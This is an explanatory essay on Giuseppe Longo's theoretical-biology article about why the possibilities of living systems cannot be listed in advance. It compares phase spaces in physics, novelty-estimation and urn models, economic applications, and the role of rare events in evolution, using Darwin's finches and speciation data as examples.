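# Giuseppe Longo's "How Future Depends on Past and Rare Events in Systems of Life"

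## The paper and the physics it starts from

*How Future Depends on Past and Rare Events in Systems of Life* (2018) is an article in theoretical biology by the mathematician Giuseppe Longo, published in the journal *Foundations of Science*. It concerns the limits of prediction. Physicists can often predict what a system will do, or at least how likely each outcome is, but nobody can do the same for the evolution of living things. Longo argues that physicists can do this because they know in advance everything that could happen to their systems, even when they don't know which possibility will occur. He argues that there is no such complete list for life, because the possibilities themselves change as evolution goes on, in ways that depend on the past.

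Longo came to biology from mathematical logic. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2023), he took his degree at Pisa in 1971 with a thesis on the complexity of computing recursive functions. He taught logic and computer science there until 1990, when he moved to Paris to join the national research organisation CNRS and the École Normale Supérieure. His papers in theoretical biology date mostly from after 2000. He wrote the early ones with the physicist Francis Bailly and many of the later ones with Maël Montévil. He told Bartolini in *Interview with Giuseppe Longo* that exchanges with the cancer researchers Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein are central to his work on organisms. His training in logic shows in the kind of result he seeks. He presents the article's thesis as a negative result, perhaps a minor one, and recalls that negative results have opened whole fields before, as when the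 theory of computation grew out of Gödel's proof that no consistent set of axioms of the usual kind can settle every question of arithmetic.

The article's central claim had already appeared in a 2012 paper, *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, in which Longo, Montévil and the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argued that no law like those of physics determines the course of evolution. They replaced causes with enablement, which means making a new form of life viable without causing or determining it, as a new habitat may do. They did not object to physical explanations of an organ that already exists, such as how a heart pumps. They also pointed to earlier hints of the idea in a book by Kauffman and in one by Bailly and Longo.

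Three years later, Longo (2015) focused on the dependence on the past in *Come il futuro dei sistemi viventi dipende dal passato* ("How the future of living systems depends on the past"), a preliminary analysis in the Italian journal *Paradigmi*. Neither its title nor its abstract mentions rare events. The English article, which appeared online in September 2017 and in print the next year, introduced them. *Selected publications by Giuseppe Longo, after 1990*, Longo's own list, gives the English article a slightly different title, which includes "Past Histories".

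### Observables, phase space and state

Longo builds his case on a comparison with physics, and the comparison needs three terms. An observable is a property that a theory chooses to describe and measure. Take a pendulum, a weight of mass *m* on a light rod of length *L*. A photograph gives its angle *θ* from the vertical. That is not enough to say where the weight will be a moment later, since it may be swinging left or right, fast or slow. Add the momentum *p* (for a pendulum, *mL*² times the rate at which the angle changes) and the gap closes. With *g* for the strength of gravity, and leaving friction aside, Newton's laws give the rate of change of both quantities from their present values alone:

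d*θ*/d*t* = *p*/(*mL*²)

d*p*/d*t* = −*mgL* sin *θ*

The pair (*θ*, *p*) is the state of the pendulum. The phase space, or space of possibilities, is the set of all states the system can be in, given the chosen observables and the parameters (here *m*, *L* and *g*, which stay constant). As the pendulum swings, its state traces a curve through this space. Two curves never cross, because the equations allow only one path from each state. Once the pendulum is in a given state, its later motion is the same whether a hand or a gust of wind set it going.

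A system like this is state-determined, meaning that its present state, fully described, fixes its future or the probabilities of its futures, however it got there. The term comes up in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, where Ashby (1960) gave it a chapter in *The State-determined System*. Krippendorff's *State-Determined* contrasts these systems with history-determined ones and says that looking further into a state-determined system's past adds nothing to understanding or predictability. In a passage that the Principia Cybernetica Web reproduces, Ashby cautions that knowing the state gives complete knowledge only of the system as someone has abstracted it, not of the real machine, which is probably inexhaustible. The two equations above, for example, leave out rust on the pivot.

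The choice of observables therefore matters a great deal, and Longo and colleagues count it among the major challenges for a theoretical physicist. The founders of thermodynamics chose pressure, volume and temperature and disregarded the particles that make up a gas. Physicists use energy and momentum because they are conserved. Emmy Noether's theorem ties each conservation law to a symmetry. Energy is conserved if the laws of physics are the same at every moment, and momentum is conserved if they are the same at every place. According to Longo, symmetries also let a physicist describe an infinite space in a few words. The pendulum has infinitely many states, but "every angle with every momentum" covers them all, including those no pendulum has ever been in.

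### Determined, yet unpredictable

None of this makes physics predictable, and Longo doesn't claim it does. Henri Poincaré showed around 1890 that the motion of three bodies under gravity, say the Sun and two planets, can be unpredictable even though Newton's equations determine it completely. Every measurement has a margin of error, and where the equations are non-linear, a difference too small to measure can grow until it changes the outcome. If an error doubles at every step, an error of one part in a million is as large as the whole quantity after twenty steps, and measuring a thousand times more finely delays this by only ten steps.

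The unpredictability comes from the equations and the measurement together. Longo (2020), in *Naturalizing Physics*, describes a young physicist who showed him a computer simulation of turbulence. Longo asked him to restart it, and the motion repeated exactly, which no real fluid would do. The computer stores its starting values as exact numbers, so there is no measurement error to grow.

Chance is part of quantum mechanics itself. Schrödinger's equation fixes how the wave function changes, and physicists use the wave function to calculate the probability of each possible measurement result. The theory does not determine which result a single measurement will give. But the wave function changes within a Hilbert space, often with infinitely many dimensions, that the physicist has defined beforehand. Longo (2019) points out in *Mathematical Infinity “in prospettiva” and Spaces of Possibilities*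 that the spaces of quantum theory allow from the outset even for particles to appear and disappear.

In both classical and quantum physics, the physicist cannot predict which value will occur but knows the range of possible values. Longo's favourite illustration is a die, whose randomness concerns six possibilities, "no more, no less" (Longo, 2020, *Thinking Beyond the “Epidemic of Epidemics”*). The chance of a four is one in six because there are six faces and the symmetry of the cube favours none of them. Suppose that the die could now and then land on a face that nobody has described, and that the number of such faces might change between throws. We could no longer calculate the chance of a four this way, because we would have no fixed number of faces to divide by. A gambler could add an entry for "anything else" and guess its probability, but he could not work out that probability from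 the shape of the die or a record of past throws.

The problem in that case is that the space has not been described, not that it is too large. A dart thrown at random at a ruler can land on infinitely many points, but the chance that it lands in the first third is still one in three, because we can compare lengths instead of counting outcomes as we did for the die. Mathematicians have extended this idea of measure to much stranger spaces, but they need to know what a space is before they can measure part of it.

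### When the route matters in physics

An obvious objection is that physics has path dependence too. In some physical systems, the result depends on the route as well as the endpoints. If that counts as history, Longo has drawn the line between physics and life in the wrong place. He answers first with an example from geometry, parallel transport, which was introduced by Tullio Levi-Civita and is used in general relativity. It is a rule for carrying an arrow across a surface without twisting it relative to the surface.

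A traveller at the North Pole holds an arrow level with the ground, pointing down the Greenwich meridian, and carries it along that meridian to the equator. The traveller then turns east and walks a quarter of the way round the globe, keeping the arrow pointing south. Finally, the traveller walks north to the pole along the meridian at 90 degrees east, with the arrow still pointing south, directly backwards. At the pole, the arrow points down the meridian the traveller has just climbed, so it has turned by 90 degrees, though the traveller never twisted it. On a flat floor, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, and an arrow carried round one in this way returns pointing in its original direction. The traveller's route was a triangle with three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees, and the surplus of 90 degrees equals the angle through which the arrow turned.

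If we record only the traveller's position, we need the journey to explain why the arrow has changed direction on the return to the pole. But the arrow's direction can also be measured there. Once it is part of the state, "at the pole, arrow towards Greenwich" and "at the pole, arrow towards 90 degrees east" are two different points of the phase space, and what the arrow does on the next journey depends only on which of them is the starting point. Any other loop that encloses an eighth of the globe, walked in the same sense, leads to the same state. The present state includes the route's whole effect, so the physicist doesn't need to know the route.

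Reinforced random walks can be treated the same way. In these models, a particle moves randomly over a network and tends to return to where it has been. Suppose each link starts with a weight of 1, each crossing adds 1, and the probability of taking an available link is proportional to its weight. At a junction of two links, after two trips out and back along the left one, the weights are 5 and 1, so the chance of going left again is five in six. Calculating that chance requires the particle's position and the current weights, but not the order of the earlier crossings. The model also specifies every link in the network from the start.

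Longo and colleagues discuss glass, a more physical example. The final state of a piece of glass depends on how it cooled. But the possible states are much alike, and physicists describe their differences fairly well by letting the usual thermodynamic quantities depend on time while keeping the phase space fixed.

For some complex systems, Longo leaves open whether adding hidden parameters and observables will always restore state determination. His point is that when the past seems to matter, physicists look for the missing observable and enlarge the state space until the present state is enough. The examples of the sphere and the random walk don't rule out a biologist trying the same, by including in the description of an organism every trace its past has left. Longo therefore needs a reason why this must fail, and he argues that the observables one would have to add cannot be listed before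 evolution has produced them.

### The time of processes and the time of history

Some physical systems plainly change in one direction. A flame burns down, a hurricane forms, travels and dies, and a thin layer of fluid heated from below organises itself into rolling currents known as Bénard cells. Each process is irreversible, and one can time it with a clock. Longo says these systems have a time of processes but no historical time. A single flame changes from moment to moment, but he says flames have been of the same type for four billion years, and the same mathematics fits them all. Forecasters can even give probabilities for a hurricane's path. Over the same four billion years, life went from bacteria to mammals, and a model of bacteria is little help in understanding how a mammalian embryo takes shape. Longo uses "historical time" for the time marked out by changes in the phase space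 and by rare events. It runs along the same physical dimension as the time of processes, but one observes different things along it.

The figure of four billion years is geologically imprecise, because the early Earth had hardly any of the free oxygen that fire needs and no forests to fuel it. This does not affect the distinction, because the equations of combustion applied to the first flame on Earth, whenever it burned, and no later flame has required an observable that those equations lack.

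Cosmology is a harder case because the universe has a past, which astronomers reconstruct much as palaeontologists reconstruct the past of life. In the 2018 article, Longo replies that the equations of cosmology still work from the current state. Two years later, in *Naturalizing Physics*, he is less sure. He writes that the formation of a star is a process, since stars come in a few possible types, but that fundamental constants and new observables, perhaps even space and time, may have emerged in the early universe. By his own definition that would be history, and it would have happened before life existed.

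## Why the possibilities of life cannot be listed in advance

Whatever happened in the early universe, Longo has no doubt that life keeps producing new observables. His argument has five steps:

1. The observables of biology are phenotypes, the observable characteristics of organisms.
2. Evolution produces new phenotypes and, along with them, new environments.
3. Nobody can describe these phenotypes and environments before they appear.
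4. A probability measure needs a given space of outcomes.
5. So future phenotypes, in general, have no probabilities.

Longo's argument depends largely on his choice of phenotypes as observables. A physicist could describe a bird using familiar observables, the positions and momenta of its particles. Longo chooses phenotypes because Darwin's theory is about them. Organisms inherit traits with modifications, and selection acts on whole organisms in their surroundings. A mutation may begin as a quantum event in a single molecule, but Longo and colleagues point out that any new trait it leads to does not belong to the phase space of quantum theory. Whether the trait lasts depends on the body it appears in and on that body's environment.

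Some dinosaurs had feathers long before any of them flew. According to Longo, these feathers allegedly regulated body heat, and did so for tens of millions of years. Feathers later served for display and flight. Biologists call this kind of reuse exaptation, a term that Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced in 1982. Only the feathered dinosaurs that flew have descendants today. A biologist studying the early feathered dinosaurs could have measured the length, weight and warmth of a feather, but would have had no reason to measure lift.

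Even a clever observer who thought of flight, perhaps because insects were already flying, would have been picking one future use with no way to know how many others to weigh it against. The same problem arises with the die whose undescribed faces come and go. Longo calls the description of a new phenotype "time-incompressible", meaning that it cannot be generated before the event.

### Enablement and the radio box

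The surroundings change along with the organisms. *Economics for a creative world* (Koppl, Kauffman and colleagues, 2014), which Longo co-wrote, gives the example of the swim bladder, a sac that keeps some fish from sinking or rising. It probably evolved from a lung that had taken in water. Once fish had swim bladders, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live only in them. Anyone listing that way of life in advance would have had to list swim bladders first, then everything that might live in one.

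Longo says that the swim bladder enables the worm rather than causing it, because physics and biology start from different assumptions about what happens when nothing interferes. In classical physics, a body left alone carries on as before, so a change of motion needs a cause. Organisms left alone reproduce, and their offspring vary. A new habitat therefore doesn't have to make worms vary in any particular direction, since variants appear anyway and some of them can now survive where none could before. Longo and colleagues keep the word "cause" for a difference that produces another difference, such as a mutation that alters a trait.

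The biologist François Jacob compared evolution to tinkering. Longo takes from him the example of someone who uses the frame of an old chair to build a box for a radio. It is not the best possible box, but one can sit on it while listening. Longo uses this example to argue against the idea that evolution drives organisms towards an optimum. An optimum requires a fixed scale for ranking the alternatives. If one hand scores 9 for grasping branches and 3 for patting things flat, while another scores 5 and 8, neither is better overall until someone decides how much each use matters. Nobody can score the hands for uses that do not exist yet.

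Longo adds that an organ perfect for one job would be useless for others, which would rule out exaptation, and that an optimal organism would die as soon as its environment changed. The last point goes too far, because an animal can be the best of its kind in today's conditions and merely mediocre in tomorrow's. The argument also doesn't apply to a biologist who works out how many eggs a bird should lay to raise the most chicks, because that biologist has fixed both the alternatives and the measure used to compare them. It does count against the belief that evolution as a whole is progressing towards an optimum. Longo remarks that 99% of species have disappeared, whereas a river never goes wrong.

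### A list of every sequence

An obvious objection is that the possible DNA and protein sequences can be listed in advance. DNA is a string of four chemical letters, so there are 4ⁿ possible strings of length *n*, and a computer could in principle print them all. Proteins are chains of twenty kinds of amino acid, so there are 20²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶⁰, possible chains of length 200. Both lists are complete, and the first includes the DNA of every animal that will ever live.

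Longo and colleagues point out that the universe could never produce every possible protein. They say that even if each of its 10⁸⁰ particles made a new one in every Planck time (about 10⁻⁴³ seconds), making them all would take 10³⁹ times the lifetime of the universe. On their own assumptions, the figure should be nearer 10¹¹⁹ times the universe's present age. Most possible proteins will therefore never exist, and history helps determine which ones do. But a large number of possibilities does not by itself rule out probabilities, as the example of the dart and the ruler showed.

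Montévil (2018) gives a better reply in *Possibility spaces and the notion of novelty*. Composers write with a finite set of signs, so we can define the set of all possible scores, which includes every future symphony. But the philosopher Henri Bergson held that a symphony is not possible, in any positive sense, before it is real, because anyone with a complete idea of it would already have composed it. Montévil thinks that Bergson is right, and also that the set is well defined. The definition covers all the scores at once by what they have in common, which is enough for a printer, but it does not separate the scores that make musical sense from the rest. Separating them requires considering the particular piece and its listeners, since Erik Satie's work would probably not have made much sense to Bach. Montévil calls the scores "pre-possibilities".

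Longo argues that DNA sequences are pre-possibilities for organisms, even if we assume that DNA determines everything about them. The four letters are enough to explain how a cell copies its DNA or how a laboratory reads it, but no general rule leads from a sequence to a body that works. The genetic code gives the order of amino acids in a protein, but the protein's biological function is what it does for the rest of the organism, and the way organisms use their DNA has also evolved. He notes that a caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes have identical DNA, so a list of sequences would have one entry for two very different bodies. In a gas, the exact arrangement of molecules would not matter in this way. The molecules might spell a word by chance, but the word would have no effect, and physicists can reason about all the arrangements together.

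Montévil uses a toy system to argue that listing the states of all the particles instead would not help. The system starts with a number written in base 27, with the letters and the space as digits, chosen so that the digits spell out a passage by Bergson. Each step moves the point one place to the right and drops the digit in front of it. This deterministic and chaotic rule produces Bergson's text letter by letter, but choosing the number requires already having the text. A different number gives Shakespeare, and nearly all numbers give gibberish. In the same way, a law for particles might determine every animal yet contain no information about animals, because everything particular to them would be in the starting conditions.

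Montévil shows that a list of sequences is not a list of phenotypes, but this does not mean that phenotypes have no probabilities. If a sequence and its surroundings determined the organism, the probabilities of sequences and surroundings would give organisms probabilities too, even if no one could calculate them. Montévil uses "possibility" to mean something a theoretician can state explicitly. Longo similarly treats unpredictability as relative to a theory, and allows that something like Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the state of every particle, might one day account for evolutionary novelty. The fifth step is therefore safest as a claim about what biologists can derive from their theory. The stronger reading has long been disputed. Tahar (2024), in *Historicity, Temporalities, and Causality*, finds in Darwin's writings both the idea that time brings forth new processes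 and the idea that evolution seems unpredictable only because we are ignorant of its causes.

### The chance of something new

Statisticians have a different objection, which is that they can estimate the chance of something new without being able to name it. Suppose a biologist traps 1,000 animals in a forest, and 50 of them belong to species caught only once. Under the Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, the chance that the next animal belongs to a species not yet caught is 50/1,000, or 5%.

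To see why, suppose the biologist sets aside one of the 1,000 animals at random. There is a 5% chance that it is one of the 50, the only animals whose species are missing from the other 999. If the animals arrive in no special order, the next one caught is in almost the same position relative to the 1,000 as this one is to the 999. More formally, if *pᵢ* is the chance that any one catch belongs to species *i*, the *N*th animal is the first of species *i* with probability *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ᴺ⁻¹. The sum of these probabilities over all species is the chance that the *N*th animal belongs to a new species. The expected number of species caught exactly once among *N* animals is *N* times this sum, so the biologist can estimate the chance of a new species by dividing the observed number by *N*, without knowing the *pᵢ* or how many species there are.

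The calculation assumes that the *pᵢ* stay the same from one catch to the next, which requires the same forest, the same traps and no great change in the animals. It also assumes fixed criteria for a species, since a taxonomist who splits one species into two can change the figure of 50. The biologist still doesn't know whether the new species will be a shrew or a bat. More importantly, it is new only to the biologist, because it already lived in the forest. Over evolutionary time, new forms of life and new habitats change the frequencies that the calculation assumes are constant.

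Even so, the estimate refutes a careless version of Longo's argument. We can assign a probability to "something not seen before" without listing all outcomes, because "seen" and "not seen" form a valid sample space with two members.

Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, go further with a model in which the number of possibilities grows. They start from Pólya's urn, in which one draws a coloured ball and puts it back with extra balls of the same colour. In their version, drawing a colour for the first time also adds colours that were not in the urn before. This represents what Kauffman calls the adjacent possible, the things that become possible given what already exists. *Taylor's law in innovation processes* (2020) gives the rules in full. Suppose, for example, that the urn starts with one red, one blue and one green ball. Each draw adds two balls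 of the colour drawn, and the first draw of any colour also adds one ball each of two new colours. If red comes up first, the urn then holds three red balls and one each of blue, green, yellow and violet. The chance that the next draw brings a colour not drawn before is 4/7. If red comes up again, that chance falls to 4/9.

Triggering affects how fast novelties accumulate. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) contrasts it with Hoppe's older urn model of genetic mutation, in which new colours keep appearing but none triggers others. The number of colours then grows only as the logarithm of the number of draws, so going from a thousand draws to a million roughly doubles it. With triggering, the number of colours can grow as a power of the number of draws. If that power is one half, the same increase in draws multiplies the number of colours by about 32.

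So a space can expand and still have definite probabilities at every step. Here it does because the rule of expansion never changes and the colours are only labels. Violet and yellow can do the same things, whereas a feather that starts being used for flight changes what can happen next and how. A variant in *The dynamics of higher-order novelties* (2023) puts new colours in a group related to the colour that triggered them, but the colours still have no function. Longo's argument concerns the content of novelties, and these models suggest that one may be able to predict how fast novelties appear without predicting what they will be.

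Longo also still hopes for a mathematics of content. In 2020 he welcomed work by Sarti and colleagues in which the operators in a system's equations interact and produce new constraints, and with them new phase spaces, so that the equations change as the system develops.

### Blind fish and flightless birds

Some new species do not enlarge the space of possibilities. Longo mentions the 170 species of blind cave fish and the kiwi, whose ancestors seem to have flown to New Zealand, where they found no predators and plenty of insects on the ground. Anyone who knew about eyes and wings could have listed their loss beforehand. Longo accepts that these species may have formed within a given list of possibilities. To that extent he agrees with the mathematician René Thom, who held that the landscape of possible solutions exists before the chance events that select one of them.

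Longo maintains that such cases are the exception and that most evolutionary change brings new phenotypes. He offers no count, and it would be hard to make one. A longer beak is a new value of an old observable. But if it can open a seed that no bird could open before, whether that counts as a new observable or just more length depends on how finely one describes a beak, and Longo has no rule for deciding.

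### New goods

Economists also describe their subject as movement through a space. In a standard model, each price and each quantity is an axis, and equations determine the economy's path up to a random error. Koppl and colleagues apply Longo's biological argument to these models and object that the axes keep changing. They cite an estimate of about 300 goods among the Yanomami of the Amazon and about 10 billion in New York City. Each new good adds two axes, its price and its quantity. Economists can group goods together, but new goods force them to change the groupings, and the totals may then behave differently. A model fitted to the old goods therefore does not reliably predict what a policy will do.

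The paper's best example is a screwdriver, which can serve as an antenna for a short-wave radio. Nobody could have listed that use in 1850, before anyone had thought of radio. Koppl and colleagues say that no algorithm can list all the uses of a screwdriver. Taken literally, this is doubtful, since a computer can print every possible string of letters in order of length and would eventually print a description of the antenna use. But the printout would not show which strings describe real uses.

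Koppl and colleagues are less convincing about BookScan, a Japanese company. Its founder, Yusuke Ohki, had 2,000 books cluttering his Tokyo apartment, scanned them into his iPad and realised that he had a business. The iPad's makers probably did not have this use in mind. But even if nobody foresaw the service, someone could have described it in words that everyone already understood, because people were scanning books before there were iPads. Koppl and colleagues accept that some things can be predicted. Darwin's principles allow biologists to predict that pests will become resistant to pesticides, and the paper expects economists to be able to predict similarly broad patterns. Devereaux, Koppl and Kauffman (2024), in *Creative evolution in economics*, have since built a framework for economic theory on the adjacent possible.

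Four economists published comments, and the sharpest disagreement was over causes. Koppl and colleagues had called innovation uncaused, in the strict sense that no law entails it. Witt (2014) answered in *Causality and regularity in a 'creative world'* that causality and law-like hypotheses apply to novelty too. Pelikan (2014), in a comment that shares the paper's main title, supported the move away from mechanistic models but saw two "illegitimate extensions" of sound arguments. He also found the positive proposals too abstract, and he appealed to stochastic causality, in which a cause only has to make its effect more probable.

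In their response, Koppl, Kauffman and colleagues (2014) objected that stochastic causality seems to require a set of possibilities that one can state. In a creative economy, they wrote, there is generally no probability measure unless one describes events "only in very general terms". "Seen or not seen" is about as general as a description can be, so their exception leaves room for the Good–Turing estimate and for the urns. It also gives Witt part of what he wanted, because a law for the rate of novelties is a law-like hypothesis about novelty. The word "uncaused" adds little to their case. They grant that cause and effect still operate in the economy, and their example, that mainframe computers enabled personal computers without causing them, requires only that nobody could have deduced personal computers from mainframes.

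Colander (2014), in *Creative economics for a creative world*, agreed with almost everything in the paper but predicted that mainstream economists would find it unremarkable, since they already know that the economy evolves and lack only the tools to treat it formally. Longo later wrote similarly that most historians of evolution may have taken his ideas in biology for granted. Foster (2015), in *Next steps toward an economics for a creative world*, thought the paper did not criticize mainstream economics enough.

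Colander also proposed that economists treat policy as a kind of engineering, which looks for the best achievable change in a poorly understood situation. Koppl and colleagues replied that "best" requires ranking possibilities within a space given in advance, the same objection Longo raises to the idea of optimal organisms. They admitted they could not agree on what to do instead. Longo wanted an urgent collective response to the damage people may be doing to the ecosystem, perhaps with rules that change as new chemicals appear.

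## How the past, variability and rare events shape what comes next

Longo argues that nobody can list the possibilities of life in advance, but that organisms create new ones largely by putting inherited structures to new uses. He calls the structures that last long enough to be reused in this way "historicized invariants".

### Memory and DNA

In mathematics, an invariant is whatever stays the same under a definite set of transformations. For example, a circle's radius does not change when the circle is rotated about its centre by any angle. A historicized invariant stays only roughly the same through contexts that nobody can list beforehand, each of which may alter it. Longo concedes that this definition is informal.

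Longo's first example is memory. A cat that has chased many mice can forget the colour of the floor and remember something about how mice run, so it can catch one in a room it has never seen. Longo borrows two terms from the philosophy of time, "retention" for what the animal keeps and "protention" for the anticipation this makes possible. On his account, animals remember in order to act. They rework a memory each time they recall it, because the situation and purpose are new. An animal facing something unfamiliar may blend several old experiences into a new response. The memory trace need not stay in the brain. Longo cites a 2013 experiment in which flatworms seemed to retain some of their training after losing their heads and growing new ones.

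Longo's main biological example is DNA. Lanfredini and Longo (2016), in *Epistemology of the Inert and Epistemology of the Living*, liken a cell's use of its DNA to interpretation, because what the cell does with a sequence depends on the circumstances. Mutation, viruses and selection shaped the sequence in conditions that may no longer exist, and cells now use it in new ones. For example, some stretches of DNA that once jumped around the genome now help switch genes on and off.

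*A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) identifies a tension in the idea of an invariant that changes. An organism keeps regenerating its own organisation, which looks like a fixed point, but history requires the space containing that point to change. The paper builds on the work by Sarti and colleagues that Longo welcomed in 2020, and its two kinds of time correspond roughly to Longo's time of processes and historical time.

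### Is the present enough?

Longo concludes from this that even a perfect description of an organism at one instant, such as Laplace's demon might have, would not be enough to determine what comes next. One of his reasons is that living functions take time, so a snapshot of an animal shows only the anatomy of a dead one. This reason is weak. As with the photograph of the pendulum, we can add motion to the description, and the molecules in a living animal move differently from those in a dead one.

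The better reason is that a structure may have possibilities that its present use doesn't reveal. Some differences in DNA, called cryptic genetic variation, have visible effects only when conditions change. Descendants may also recover a trait that their ancestors lost. Longo argues that one needs to know what a structure used to do to know what it might do. He calls access to past states and functions diachronic measurement, as opposed to synchronic measurement of the present. Physics has known limits on how fine a synchronic measurement can be. Diachronic measurement should get worse the further back one goes, and most of the past has left nothing to measure. Biologists also may not know which lost functions to look for.

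Biologists rely on knowledge of evolutionary history where they can get it. Birds and insects both use wings to fly, but a bird's wing is a modified front leg, and its arrangement of bones makes sense only to someone who knows that.

Suppose, though, that two bacteria with different histories were identical down to the last atom and lived in identical surroundings. If the past affects the future only through the traces it has left, their possible futures would have the same probabilities. Cryptic variation is consistent with this. It doesn't show in an organism's body, but it is present in the DNA, which a complete description would include.

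Experiments on bacteria show how such traces of the past affect later evolution. In *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon*, Karkare, Lai and colleagues (2021) studied 24 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* that had evolved for 8,000 generations in environments containing lactose. Eight populations lacked a common mutation that usually helps bacteria in those environments. The mutation arises so often that every population should have acquired it if it had remained as beneficial as it was in the ancestor. When the researchers introduced it into the populations that lacked it, it made no difference or did harm. Earlier changes had altered its effect, and the researchers could detect this by testing the present bacteria.

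*Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* (2023) distinguishes two meanings of historical contingency: an outcome may depend on the preceding state, or the same state may lead to different outcomes. Neither meaning requires the past to affect the outcome without leaving a trace.

Most of what Longo writes can be read as a claim about knowledge. He says, for instance, that what an organism does next may depend on traces too small to measure, which limits what an observer can know. He also makes a claim about biological meaning. To call something a wing is to say what it does in an animal's life, and that information is missing from a list of atoms. Both claims are compatible with the physical account of an existing heart that Longo and colleagues allowed in 2012. Lanfredini and Longo go further than the biological examples require. Following Bergson, they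 write of a past that flows onto the present, and they treat history as constitutive where others would put the present first.

Longo is right that organisms are not state-determined if "state" means what a biologist can describe in terms of phenotypes and their functions, but he has not shown this for the complete physical state.

### Why variation keeps life stable

Organisms, unlike electrons, are never quite alike. Even the cells of one liver differ slightly, because a dividing cell never copies its DNA or shares out its proteins perfectly. Longo thinks this variation helps keep life stable, so he doesn't regard it as noise. Engineers often make a machine reliable by adding spare copies of a part, but the copies share the same weaknesses, so whatever breaks one may break them all. Organisms often use different parts with overlapping functions instead, which biologists call degeneracy.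 An immune system that made only its best antibody, even in a million copies, would have no defence against a virus that antibody didn't fit.

Variation in a population makes a change of conditions less likely to kill every member. It also occasionally produces an individual that may found a new species. Longo calls such individuals "hopeful monsters", using the phrase in Stephen Jay Gould's broad sense. Most fail, but a few find surroundings they can live in, which may be unusual too. More variation isn't always better. A large change to a working body is usually harmful, so Longo speaks of diversity within a range of viability.

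### What makes an event rare

Longo says that rare events mark out historical time. But "rare" normally means "improbable", and he has denied that new phenotypes, in general, have probabilities. He replies that biologists judge rarity afterwards. Once a new form has spread, they can see that its first bearers, or the conditions that let them survive, were a small proportion of what existed at the time.

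Physicists can do more than this with large-deviation theory, which calculates how fast the probability of an unusual result shrinks. Toss a fair coin *n* times. For any share *a* above one half, the chance that at least that share of the tosses are heads falls roughly as e^(−*nI*), where

*I* = *a* ln(2*a*) + (1 − *a*) ln(2(1 − *a*))

For 60% heads, *I* is about 0.02. The chance of at least 60 heads in 100 tosses is about 3%, and the chance of at least 600 in 1,000 is about one in seven billion. The formula comes from comparing the number of sequences with that many heads to the total number of sequences, 2ⁿ, so it depends on having the full list of possible sequences.

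*Global Stability Properties of the Climate* (2019) models how random disturbances can cause rare jumps from one stable climate state to another. It speculates that the same mathematics might help explain how evolution can take very different paths. However, the model's equations fix the stable states before any jump happens, and Longo would say that evolution has no such states fixed in advance.

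Longo also holds that rare events seldom shape the behaviour of physical systems but help to shape every evolutionary path. He sometimes uses "rare" too broadly, as when he writes that each cell and organism is rare because its history is unique. Every deal from a pack of cards is rare in that sense, and such rarity doesn't explain why some events matter more than others. Counting proportions is more useful but invites hindsight bias, because anyone who looks back from a successful species will find something unusual near its beginning and may give it too much credit.

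### Thirty years of finches

One of Longo's examples is Darwin's finches, whose evolution he connects with rare and severe El Niño events. For *Unpredictable Evolution in a 30-Year Study of Darwin's Finches* (2002), Grant and Grant measured birds of two species every year from 1973 on Daphne Major, a small island in the Galápagos. A drought in 1976–77 left mostly large, hard seeds, and medium ground finches with deep beaks survived best. The El Niño of 1983 brought heavy rain, plants with small seeds spread, and selection then favoured smaller beaks. According to *Fluctuating selection* (2010), beak depth increased at a rate equivalent to 2.6% a year and then decreased at about 0.9% a year.

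The immediate response to selection was predictable. The predicted change in the next generation is the change that selection makes in the average, multiplied by heritability, the share of the variation due to inheritance. If the survivors' beaks are on average 0.5 mm deeper than those of the whole population, and heritability is 0.8, the next generation's beaks should be 0.4 mm deeper. In ten cases that Grant and Grant checked, predicted and observed changes had a correlation of 0.83. Some individual traits fitted the predictions less well, partly because conditions during growth also affect a bird's size, according to a summary of their earlier work on the droughts of 1976–77 and 1984–86 in Grant (2002), *Selected Abstracts*.

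The predictions did not hold over 30 years. Grant and Grant conclude that nobody in 1973 could have predicted the average body size and beak shape of either species in 2001, because selection depended on unpredictable weather and food. The rains of 1983 also had a delayed effect. Vines smothered the cactuses, and so many female cactus finches died that males outnumbered them. When breeding resumed in 1987, two of 115 female ground finches paired with cactus finches. Such rare pairings brought ground finch genes into the cactus finch population, and the variance of its beak shape more than doubled by 2001. In *Women in evolution*, Rosemary Grant describes a new lineage that surprised the researchers even more. It had its own song and shape, and it stopped breeding with the other finches on the island.

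Another drought came in 2004, and this time the ground finches' beaks became smaller. National Geographic's *A Career Among The Finches* explains that the large ground finch had reached the island in 1982, and by 2004 there were enough of them to compete for the big seeds. The same kind of event had the opposite effect because the island was in a different state.

The finch observations support Longo's view that rare events are important, but they offer less evidence that the possibilities themselves change. Grant and Grant described the birds by the same measurements in 2001 as in 1973, so most of what they saw was change within a fixed space of possibilities, driven by weather they couldn't forecast. The new lineage is closer to the kind of change Longo has in mind.

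### Rates for rare events

Longo also relies on Venditti, Meade and Pagel (2010), who concluded that a single rare event is usually enough to produce a new species. They took 101 evolutionary trees of animals, plants and fungi and compared the lengths of the branches between one split and the next. If species split after many small changes have accumulated, branch lengths should cluster around a typical value. If one chance event is enough, and such events come at a constant rate *λ*, the share of branches longer than *t* should be e^(−*λt*), which gives many short branches and a few long ones. This curve fitted best in 78% of the trees. Of the two models of accumulating changes, one fitted best in 8% of the trees and the other in none. In *New species evolve in bursts*, Pagel told Smith that speciation is about "happy accidents", such as the rise of a mountain range.

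O'Hara (2010), in *Branch Lengths and Species*, was not convinced. Most of the models can produce almost the same curve, and the method slightly favored the simplest one, which has a single parameter. If only first places were counted, the simplest model would usually rank first even if the trees held no information about which model was right. In *More on Branch Lengths and Species* (2010), he added that the branches measure genetic change instead of years, and that trees of living species leave out the extinct ones. He concluded that the data contain no strong evidence against a constant rate but don't establish one.

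If Venditti and colleagues are right, their result is a problem for Longo, because a constant rate is a probability law for rare events. It also means that a species that has gone a long time without splitting is as likely to split next as one that has just formed, so this part of its past makes no difference. As with the urn models, though, we cannot tell from the rate what the new species will be like.

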